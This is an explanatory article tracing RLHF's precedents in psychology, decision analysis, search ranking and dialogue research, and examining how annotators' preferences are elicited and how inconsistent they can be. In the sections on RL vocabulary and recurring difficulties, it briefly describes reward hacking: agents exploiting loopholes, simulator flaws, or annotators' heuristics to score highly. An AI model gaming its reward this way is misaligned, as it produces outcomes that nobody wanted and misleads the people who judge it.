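# Historical precedents for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)

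## The three steps of RLHF and where they came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. It became widely known at the end of 2022 with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and it is still a standard stage in building a language model. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. Psychologists, search-engine researchers, roboticists and the builders of telephone dialogue systems had each worked on one or more of its parts before the method had a name, sometimes decades before.

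### One comparison, followed through

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of two answers to the same message. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer bluntly tells them to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run and some rest.

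In the first step, an annotator, a person paid to judge outputs, reads two answers to a user's message and picks the warmer one. The record contains the message, both answers and the choice, but usually not the reason for it.

In the second step, engineers fit a reward model, a function that takes any answer and returns a number. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one score instead of the next word. Suppose it first scores the blunt answer 0.2 and the warm one 0.1. Fitting shifts the scores until they agree with the annotator, say to −0.4 and 1.0. Only the gap between the scores matters. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.4 means odds of about four to one that a person would choose the warm answer. A single comparison provides little information, so engineers collect many. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning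 to summarize from human feedback*, published 64,832 comparisons for just the task of summarising Reddit posts.

The third step changes the language model itself. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The blunt reply, for example, might fall from six answers in ten to two. Nobody has to read these answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this stage for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Designers usually subtract from the score a KL penalty that grows as the model drifts from the starting model, partly because the reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling its training data.

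The split saves a lot of human time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that some learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would be too expensive to have a person grade. Their agents, which played video games and moved simulated robots, needed human comparisons on less than 1% of what they did.

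Writers number the steps differently. The count above follows Stiennon and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues also count three steps, but they start with people writing model answers for the system to imitate, and they combine collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model into one step. The procedures are nearly the same, because Stiennon and colleagues also began with a model trained to imitate human-written summaries but did not number that part. By 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training sequence. Lambert puts it alongside imitation of good answers and a newer kind of training on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

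### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning in general, where an agent (anything that acts and learns) tries actions and adjusts. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment it measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action, such as "heater on below 70". A trajectory is the alternating sequence of temperatures and actions in a run. Policy optimisation starts from a more or less random policy and changes it to increase the expected reward.

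For a chatbot, the policy is the language model. The trajectory is usually one prompt and one answer, with a single reward once the answer is complete. More importantly, the reward comes from a fitted reward model, because nobody can write down the reward for a reassuring reply to a nervous speaker in one line, as an engineer can for the thermostat.

That substitution makes reward hacking possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for cases where an agent exploits loopholes in its reward to get a high score while producing an outcome nobody wanted. Its examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The chatbot could fail in a similar way. If annotators keep choosing sympathetic answers, the reward model may come to score sympathy itself highly, and the policy may end up consoling people who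 only asked a factual question.

### The earlier lines of work

The table lists the main lines of work in rough order of date, with the step each one dealt with. Some of them produced a working version of a step but seem to have had no influence on RLHF.

| Period | Line of work | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s to 1950s | Psychologists and statisticians model choices between two options; Bradley and Terry publish their formula in 1952 | Human judgement; fitting a score |
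| 1970s to 2000s | Decision analysts work out how to question people about their preferences, and which question to ask next | Human judgement |
| 1989 to 2005 | Search-engine researchers fit ranking functions to ratings, and later to clicks | Human judgement; fitting a score |
| Late 1990s on | Dialogue researchers predict callers' satisfaction and train telephone systems on the prediction | Fitting a score; changing the policy |
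| 2000 on | Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour | Fitting a score |
| 2001 to 2017 | People give an agent reward or punishment while they watch it act | Human judgement; changing the policy |
| 2000s to 2018 | AI safety researchers look for goals that nobody has to write by hand | The case for learning the reward |
| 2011 to 2017 | Preference-based reinforcement learning trains agents on comparisons of behaviour | All three |
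| 2015 to 2020 | Language researchers train translators, chatbots and summarisers against a score | Changing the policy, for text |

### Two accounts of the origin

Published histories of RLHF start at different points. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins in 1662 with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook that taught readers to weigh the probability of a good or evil as well as its size. It continues through Jeremy Bentham, who thought that everything in life could be weighed, Frank Ramsey, whom it credits with the first quantitative version of this idea in 1931, and the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to the theorem, a person whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some function. A second strand comes from the psychology of animal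 learning and from control theory, where Richard Bellman's 1957 equation gave a way to compute future reward. RLHF combines the two strands by treating a preference as a reward.

Lambert and colleagues are mainly interested in the assumptions that RLHF inherited along with its mathematics. They call these "vestigial assumptions" and argue that they return as blind spots. Some are explicit premises of a theory, such as the premise that any preference can be measured, while others are rarely stated habits of practice, such as treating choices between pairs as an adequate basis for human values. In control engineering, the reward is the same whenever the system is in the same state and takes the same action, and there is often a definite best solution, such as the least energy used. Annotators' preferences, however, may shift as they label many examples in a row, yet the fitting procedure treats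 every comparison as independent. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns a single person, whereas a reward model pools the preferences of many, and impossibility theorems in social choice theory show that no pooling rule meets every criterion of fairness at once. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the later textbook, Lambert repeats the argument and groups RLHF's origins into three areas: the study of preferences, optimal control together with reinforcement learning, and deep learning.

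This is a good source of hypotheses, though the 2023 paper does little to test them. It reports no experiments and closes with questions for developers, such as whether repetitive labelling changes what annotators prefer. A shared premise also doesn't show that anyone borrowed anything. The paper's timeline allows for this by using one kind of line for continuous technical development and another for looser links of motive and concept.

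In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues place RLHF between artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction. They trace its modern form to 2011, when two groups, led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. This method infers the objective from qualitative judgements ("this run was better than that one") instead of numerical rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues treat earlier experiments, in which a person rewarded the agent directly, as forerunners.

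The 2011 date depends on which methods are included. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly enough to cover numerical ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language, so the direct-reward experiments that Charles Isbell and others published in 2001 appear to qualify. The survey treats them as background because it focuses on methods that infer the objective indirectly. Another survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), traces RLHF to work by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone from 2008, in which people scored an agent's actions. A second history in Lambert's textbook, limited to recent systems, also begins with Knox and Stone.

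The long and short accounts are largely compatible. Utility theory helps explain why anyone would expect a number to represent a preference. But it does little to explain why engineers in 2017 showed people pairs of short clips, which the account by Kaufmann and colleagues explains better.

### When the name appeared

The method had no settled name for several years. Christiano and colleagues put "human preferences" in their title, and their paper uses the phrase "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" to describe other researchers' experiments. The two laboratories behind the work announced it a day apart under different headings. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) appeared on 12 June, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) on 13 June. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, used the term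 "reward modeling" and split the task into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then optimising it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to pretrained language models and used the term "reward learning".

In December 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" and applied it to the 2017 paper. Kaufmann and colleagues cite this as one of the places where the term was coined, together with Ouyang and colleagues' paper of March 2022 and OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement later that year. Because the label came after the 2017 work, a search for "RLHF" will miss nearly all of the older literature.

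### Ancestors, look-alikes and recurring difficulties

Earlier work counts as a direct ancestor when later researchers cite it and reuse something from it. When later work resembles earlier work but does not cite it, it is safer to call them parallel inventions.

The direct influences on the 2017 paper are unusually clear. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour's group, from 2012 and 2014. They say the way they question people closely follows Aaron Wilson and co-authors (2012), and they take the formula for fitting the reward from Bradley and Terry. They also cite Knox and Stone but call that algorithmic approach less similar, which weakens the case for starting the history with that work. They cite nothing from the telephone-dialogue research of the late 1990s, Isbell's experiments, the decision-theoretic work on choosing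 questions, or the studies of search-engine clicks.

Stiennon and colleagues, writing three years later, state that their approach to reward modelling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", and they cite the click studies of 2002 and 2005. They also credit their KL penalty to a 2019 paper on dialogue by Natasha Jaques and co-authors. RLHF papers thus differ in which earlier research they credit, and inverse reinforcement learning is another example. Lambert and colleagues remark that RLHF papers seldom mention it. Christiano and colleagues do, and they describe their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but Stiennon and colleagues do not cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's founding paper of 2000.

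Citations are imperfect evidence of influence. Researchers may cite earlier work in a related-work section because they noticed a similarity afterwards, and people also pick up ideas from textbooks, colleagues and previous jobs without citing a source. "Parallel invention" can therefore only mean that no link is on record.

Claiming that an old problem has returned requires more than a resemblance. The cause must be the same, the problem must show up in the same way, and the old remedy must help or fail for the same reason as before.

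Reward hacking can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that earned high rewards by exploiting flaws in a physics simulator. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser that copied whole sentences from its source and pleased the annotators, and they suspected that it was exploiting the simple heuristics annotators relied on. If they were right, the fault lay in how people judge, not in a program. Stiennon and colleagues tried a remedy suited to that kind of fault. They trained their annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The team's summaries were better, but it had also changed the size of the models and the way it collected data, so the result does not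 prove that training the annotators caused the improvement.

When a difficulty recurs, its likely cause depends on whether the methods that share it are related. If one method descends directly from the other, it may have inherited a design choice that causes the difficulty, as Lambert and colleagues would predict, and a different design might avoid it. If the methods have no recorded link, inheritance is a less likely explanation, and we have more reason to think the difficulty is part of learning from human judgement.

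## How to ask people what they prefer

Before engineers can fit a reward model, someone has to decide what to ask the annotators. An annotator who has read the two replies to the nervous speaker could give each a mark out of five, pick the better one, rank both among several others, or say what gamble they would accept in place of one of them. If the annotator has a settled preference, the choice of question shouldn't matter, and the designer can use the cheapest. Decision researchers call this assumption procedure invariance. Gambling experiments contradicted it around 1970, and the economists who first tried to defend it failed.

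### Four formats

With a numerical rating, the annotator scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5. The annotator judges each answer against their own standard, so ratings can show that two answers are both poor, which a plain comparison cannot. Rating ten answers also takes only ten judgements. Annotators for *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023) reported spending about 40 seconds on each response. But one person's 4 may be another's 3, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. In the 2023 project, annotators saw three or four responses to the same message on one page and scored them relative to each other, so their ratings were partly comparisons. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some turn ratings into comparisons, as the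 makers of the UltraFeedback dataset did when they paired the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

A pairwise comparison measures only which of two answers the annotator prefers, so the preferred answer may still be bad. The annotator has to read both answers but doesn't have to decide what each score on a scale means, and Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some tasks. Designers often also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Anthropic's engineers, like others, then discarded the strength of the preference and trained only on which answer was preferred.

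Ranking extends the comparison to a longer list and measures the order of the answers. In theory it is efficient, because ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking is harder for annotators, however, because they have to keep several long texts in mind, and misreading one answer spoils every comparison that includes it. A ranking also puts the answers in a single order, so it cannot record a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A).

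Unlike these formats, the standard gamble, which comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, gives a unit of preference. Suppose the annotator thinks the warm reply is best, a reply that ignores the question is worst, and the blunt reply is somewhere between. The researcher sets the best at 1 and the worst at 0, then offers a choice between the blunt reply for certain and a lottery that yields the best reply with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The researcher varies *p* until the annotator has no preference between the two. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, the blunt reply has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

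That 0.7 measures the risk this person would run to get something better, whereas a 4 out of 5 has no such definite meaning. This interpretation depends on four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C (transitivity). There must be some probability at which they are indifferent between the gamble and the sure option (continuity), and mixing both options with the same third one must leave their preference unchanged (independence). The format is demanding because each item takes several imaginary choices and some comfort with probabilities. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single number, although essentially none of its conditions hold for annotators, whose preferences drift and vary with context. None of the annotation interfaces he describes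 involves a gamble, so developers rely on the theorem's conclusion without using its method of measurement.

### Bets that people choose but price lower

Asking for a price is a simpler way to get a number. A person who owns a ticket to play a bet names the lowest sum they would sell it for, and they should prefer the bet they price higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, suspected that people would often choose the bet they had priced lower. In earlier work they had found that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the odds, while their prices depended mostly on the sums at stake. So they built pairs in which one bet had better odds and the other had a larger prize.

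One pair consisted of a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same:

- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then priced every bet separately. The main analysis covered six pairs. Most of the students (127, or 73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and 83% of the students never made one. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below it.

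Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that careless answering could not explain the reversals. In their model, a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and makes errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Fitting the observed frequencies requires *p*(1 − *p*) to equal 0.295, but that product can never exceed 0.25. The nearest possible value, *p* = ½, would make reversals in both directions equally common, whereas 42.5% of all responses combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and 3.1% went the opposite way. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because the students marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and their preferences were as strong when they later reversed as when they did not.

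The effect also persisted when real money was at stake. Fourteen students made each choice and set each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. The selling procedure gave them a reason to state honest prices. The wheel produced a random offer, and the student sold at that offer if it was at least the stated price, so overstating the price could only make them miss a good sale. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

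Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of them and pointed out that their answers were inconsistent. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter then described to the other five a "money pump" that could exploit them. Someone could sell a student the long shot at the student's own high price, swap it for the safe bet the student claimed to prefer, buy the safe bet back at the student's low price, and repeat. Three then changed an answer, but two refused. One student explained that the value of the long shot changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

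Lichtenstein and Slovic offered an explanation along those lines. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. The two researchers then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in a typical pair put a higher price on the long shot.

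### The economists' attempt to make it go away

Economics assumes that a person's choices reveal a stable order of preference, and David Grether and Charles Plott saw that preference reversals threatened this assumption. They state in the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), they listed thirteen possible flaws and artefacts, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the session. They raised the incentives, controlled for income and task order, let people say they were indifferent, tested whether sellers were bargaining, and ran the study themselves as economists, but the reversals remained.

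Another economist tried harder to remove the effect by putting the money on a desk in front of the participant, which lowered the rate somewhat. Only market-like experiments in the 1990s, with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, got rid of it. Collins and James (2015) likewise describe the effect as robust to Grether and Plott's changes and credit a later experiment by James Cox and Grether with reducing it. So people can learn to give matching answers when mismatched ones cost them money. This is equally compatible with their having had a hidden true preference all along and with their having learned one from the market.

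To separate the possible causes, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, added a fixed sum of money that lay between a participant's prices for the two bets and had the participant choose between it and each bet. A person whose choices were circular would take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet. A person who had priced the long shot too high would take the cash over the long shot, despite having priced the long shot above that sum. By Slovic's account, circular choices explained only 10% of the reversals. The other 90% came from the change of format, and overpricing of the long shot was by far the largest part. When the prizes were dinners and cinema passes instead of cash, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as one would expect if a question about dollars draws attention to dollar amounts.

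### Preferences made up during the question

These results persuaded Slovic that people often build a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already had. Money isn't essential to the effect. When asked to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% of people took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Amos Tversky and colleagues, who ran the study, argued that choosing makes people look for a reason they can defend, such as "it saves more lives", whereas filling in a number makes them work out a trade-off.

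If that finding carries over to chatbot answers, annotators who make pairwise comparisons will give extra weight to whichever quality they consider most important or easiest to justify, and a reward model trained on their choices will too. Slovic does not treat people's choices as more correct than the prices they give. He also limits his claim that people construct their preferences to options that are complex, important or unfamiliar, which would exclude most choices between a correct sum and an incorrect one.

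Some respondents may have no underlying opinion on which to base an answer. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a survey that asked the same American voters the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice in a row, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If people had been changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted their third better than their first answers did, but they didn't. Answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, almost perfectly fitted a model in which one group held firm opinions and the other answered at random. Bad wording could also explain the inconsistency, but Converse found evidence against this: people who had brought up an issue unprompted answered the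 same question about it far more consistently.

Survey researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. A comparison scale that doesn't allow ties leaves out the closest equivalent to "I don't know".

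### The same tests on language-model answers

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover tested whether the format matters for chatbots by having people both rate and compare the same answers and write down their reasons. (They call pairwise comparisons "rankings".) Annotators' ratings sometimes favoured one answer while their comparisons favoured the other. In one example, annotators marked an answer down heavily for being dense and ignoring the instructions and gave the other an average mark for partly following them, but were divided when comparing the two. They wrote longer reasons for comparisons than for ratings and focused on differences, such as one answer being "a bit unnatural" beside the other. The formats agreed when both answers were short and only one was right. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is systematic and results from the format.

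A newer dataset, published with *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), allows the same test on a larger scale. It contains 31,250 judgements of answers to open-ended prompts, including 12,500 comparisons. The rest are ratings from 1 to 5. Twenty-five people judged each pair, so researchers can check whether changing the format shifts a group's opinion, which a handful of annotators per item could not show.

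Conflict between annotators' ratings and their comparisons only partly repeats the preference reversal of 1971. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the old experiment as one where people chose one option and *rated* another higher, but Lichtenstein and Slovic used prices, and had found in earlier work that ratings and choices agreed, with both following the odds. So the gambling result does not itself predict this conflict, and its mechanism, in which people start from a sum of money, has no counterpart in a mark out of five. The broader account from the road-safety work, that people draw on different considerations when they rate or price something than when they choose, does carry over. The old remedy hardly does, because annotators seldom judge the same output twice and don't lose money to a market when they contradict themselves.

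The evidence on unstable answers is more direct. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people scored very similar items consistently in two datasets. PRISM contains scores for language models' replies in conversation, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language-embedding model to find near-duplicates scored by the same annotator and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

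They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, and conclude that the problem is routine and not confined to a few bad workers. The two PRISM figures can both be true only if the more inconsistent half of the annotators supplied at most about a third of the pairs, so many of the individual rates must be based on very few pairs.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt and reply were identical. One annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 57% of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. In one example of a constructed preference, a person scored an even-handed reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers based these classes on their own reading of the content, since nobody interviewed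 the annotators. Participants also scored several models' replies side by side, so some scores may have changed because the competing replies were better or worse.

PluriHarms examined how wording affects ratings. Across pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

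Less consistent annotators were also more lenient. Annotators who contradicted themselves less than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. When the team removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias and will not average out.

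It may be, but the measure itself could produce some of the pattern. Someone who scores every alarming prompt at 95 will never differ from their own scores by 15 points, however little thought they give it, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Filtering would then favour strict annotators over thoughtful ones. Still, the 18.6% shows that a data-cleaning decision can change a large share of safety labels. As the team says, it is not yet known whether the cleaned labels make a better reward model.

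### How much of the signal survives

Both datasets consist of numerical scores, whereas developers mostly train on comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether comparisons are stable. Ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. That is close to Converse's thirteen in twenty, though the scale included a tie, so guessing would have produced less than 50%. People favoured the same answer again in 74% of cases where they had first marked it "much better" and 59% where they had marked it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be chance. If it is real, engineers who reduce a graded comparison to a winner and a loser discard useful information about which judgements will last. The grades would not identify every unstable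 judgement, since strength of preference did not predict the reversals in 1971.

Inconsistent choices can still be informative. An annotator who prefers the warm reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, equivalent to a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores under the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on this preference is defensible, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept doing so when people construct the preference from sensible considerations. They object when the frequency reflects no preference at all, or when it depends on something the model should not learn, such as the order of presentation. They also grant that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than answering a survey question about abstract preferences, and that many such judgements are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. The dispute is therefore mainly about value-laden cases,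 such as political neutrality or emotional support.

Even concrete comparisons depend on what the annotator believes about the agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A person who trusts the car's driving will prefer the cliff road, and one who doesn't will prefer the inland road. The paper also reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. This change is reasonable, so a consistency test that ignored the annotator's beliefs would count a sensible judgement as noise.

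### Whose judgement it is supposed to be

What counts as an annotation error depends on why annotators are being asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators that developers tend to mix up. Under "extension", annotators judge as the designers would if they had time. Under "evidence", they help establish something independent of the designers, such as whether a statement is true or a community would find it offensive. Under "authority", they act as a small representative assembly whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

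The annotators' role affects both what to ask them and how to check their answers. "Which best fits company policy?" suits the extension role, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suits the evidence role, and a question about whether the system should be able to produce an output suits the authority role. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed with the researchers, which makes sense for the extension role. Coyne argues that disagreement is to be expected in an assembly, and that low agreement is not a sign of bad data.

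In the filtering experiment, whether to remove inconsistent annotators depends on their role. Designers can remove them if the annotators are there to extend the designers' own standards, or if they are there to provide evidence and inconsistency really signals poor judgement. Removal is harder to defend if the annotators are there to represent the public. Demographic traits did not predict who was inconsistent, so the remaining group might look just as representative demographically, but it would judge prompts more harshly than the original group. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and giving each the role that fits it, so that questions of fact and questions of what the public will tolerate can go to different people or be asked in different forms.

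## Which question to ask next

Splitting annotation into separate dimensions means asking more questions, and people will answer only a limited number. Decision analysts met this limit when they tried to measure the preferences of individual patients. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a model of prenatal testing in which a woman decides whether to have a test that can detect Down's syndrome but raises the risk of miscarriage. Each outcome combines five things: the test she had, the condition of the fetus, whether she lost the pregnancy, what she knew, and whether she could have another child. That makes 108 combinations, of which more than 70 are realistic. The standard gamble takes several questions per outcome, so at five questions each, a full interview would require at least 350. People also need training to answer such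 questions, and many still contradict themselves. Clinicians often avoided the problem by assuming that everybody had the same preferences, which led to the blanket advice to test all women over 35.

An adviser rarely needs to know the whole utility function. The aim is to find the best available option, so the interview can stop once no further answer could change the recommendation. Researchers developed two main rules for choosing questions with this aim.

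### Two rules, one example

Suppose a chatbot can send the nervous speaker the warm reply, the blunt reply, or a mixture of the two. The speaker wants either comfort or instructions, and the designers think these are equally likely. The table gives the value of each reply to each kind of user.

| Reply | User wants comfort | User wants instructions | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 10 | 0 | 10 |
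| Blunt | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 3 |

If the chatbot asks nothing, it should send the mixed reply, which is worth 7 on average, compared with 5 for either the warm or the blunt reply. But it could first ask one of two questions. In question A, it shows the user a warm and a blunt reply to some other message and asks which they prefer. Their choice correctly identifies which kind of user they are 90% of the time. In question B, it asks whether they like chatty emails, and their answer does so only 60% of the time.

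After question A, one of the two possibilities has a probability of 0.9. The matching reply is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 7 for the mixed reply, so the question is worth 9 − 7 = 2. After question B, the matching reply is worth only 6, so the mixed reply is still best. The answer gives some information about the user but cannot change the decision, so question B is worth nothing.

To compute a question's expected value of information, one works out what the best option would be worth after each possible answer, averages these values weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts what the best option is worth now. The question is worth asking if the result outweighs the time and effort of asking it.

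The other rule, minimax regret, doesn't use probabilities. Regret is how much worse an option is for a user than the best option for that user. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is again the mixed reply, at 3. The designer then looks for questions that lower this number. If the answer to question A is completely reliable, it rules out one kind of user and the regret falls to 0. But if the answer may be wrong, strictly speaking it doesn't rule out any kind of user, and the regret stays at 3.

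The rules can disagree when designers already know something about their users. If 95% of users want comfort, the warm reply is worth 9.5 before any question. Question A then adds only 0.03, because even a surprising answer makes the mixed reply only slightly better than the warm one. Minimax regret does not use the 95% figure, so a designer who uses it and trusts the answers would still value the question as highly as before.

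### Value of information with real patients' preferences

Chajewska and colleagues applied the first rule by treating a new patient's utilities as a random draw from those of earlier patients. Their program starts with the distribution of utilities in a database of those patients, finds the plan that is best on average, and asks the gamble question with the highest value of information. It then updates its estimates and repeats until the expected loss from stopping falls below a threshold. The program can move to a different outcome after a single answer, whereas a conventional interviewer keeps asking about one outcome until the patient is indifferent.

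The researchers tested the program on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, collected for an earlier study. They estimated the spread from four fifths of the women and tested on the rest, in rotation. Depending on the age they assumed for the mother, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose threshold and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the loose threshold and at most 0.015 with the stricter one. Most questions were also well away from the woman's point of indifference, and people answer such questions most reliably.

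The researchers took the women's answers from the stored utilities instead of questioning them in person, so the test shows that a few accurate answers can be enough. Chajewska and colleagues also suggest that a shorter interview makes answers more accurate because people tire less, but they did not measure this.

Their program also looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. In the chatbot example, question B had no value by itself. Two independent questions of the same quality have no value either, because two matching answers raise the probability only to 0.69, and changing the decision requires 0.7. Three matching answers raise it to 0.77, so a set of three has a small positive value of 0.2, but the program would never ask the first question because it has no value alone.

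Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives a more striking example. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, but the system does not know which two. Six of the available decisions are gambles that each lead at random to one of two neighbouring outcomes, and a seventh, the safe option, guarantees an outcome worth 0.7 to 0.8. No single answer makes any of the gambles better than the safe option, so a program that looks only one question ahead asks nothing and recommends the safe option. A program that plans a series of questions can find the right pair.

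Boutilier's planner also included a penalty for each question and the chance that an answer was wrong. But preparing it for a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions took more than three hours on a computer of the time. Because it relied on rough approximations, it also often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### Minimax regret and its simulated customers

A low average loss can include a bad recommendation for somebody. In the prenatal test, the worst loss under the loose threshold was 0.28. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, call a good average "cold comfort" to a user whose own result is far from the best. They report that procurement clients wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be losing. They argue that designers can usually set upper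 and lower bounds on a preference more easily than they can justify a probability distribution over whole utility functions. They respond to the common objection that the rule is too cautious, since it plans for the worst user imaginable, by arguing that well-chosen questions quickly reduce the worst-case loss.

Their most successful method takes the option the system would recommend now and the alternative that could beat it by the most. The next question is about whichever feature of those two options has the most uncertain value. In a simulated car-rental problem with 150 unknown quantities, worst-case regret began at about 18% of the best achievable value, fell below 2% after 80 questions, and was almost zero after 160. In a house-buying problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

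A simpler method, which always halves the largest remaining uncertainty, did much worse because it included questions about cars that nobody could rent. It learned about the customer's preferences in general, although the system only needed to choose from the available cars.

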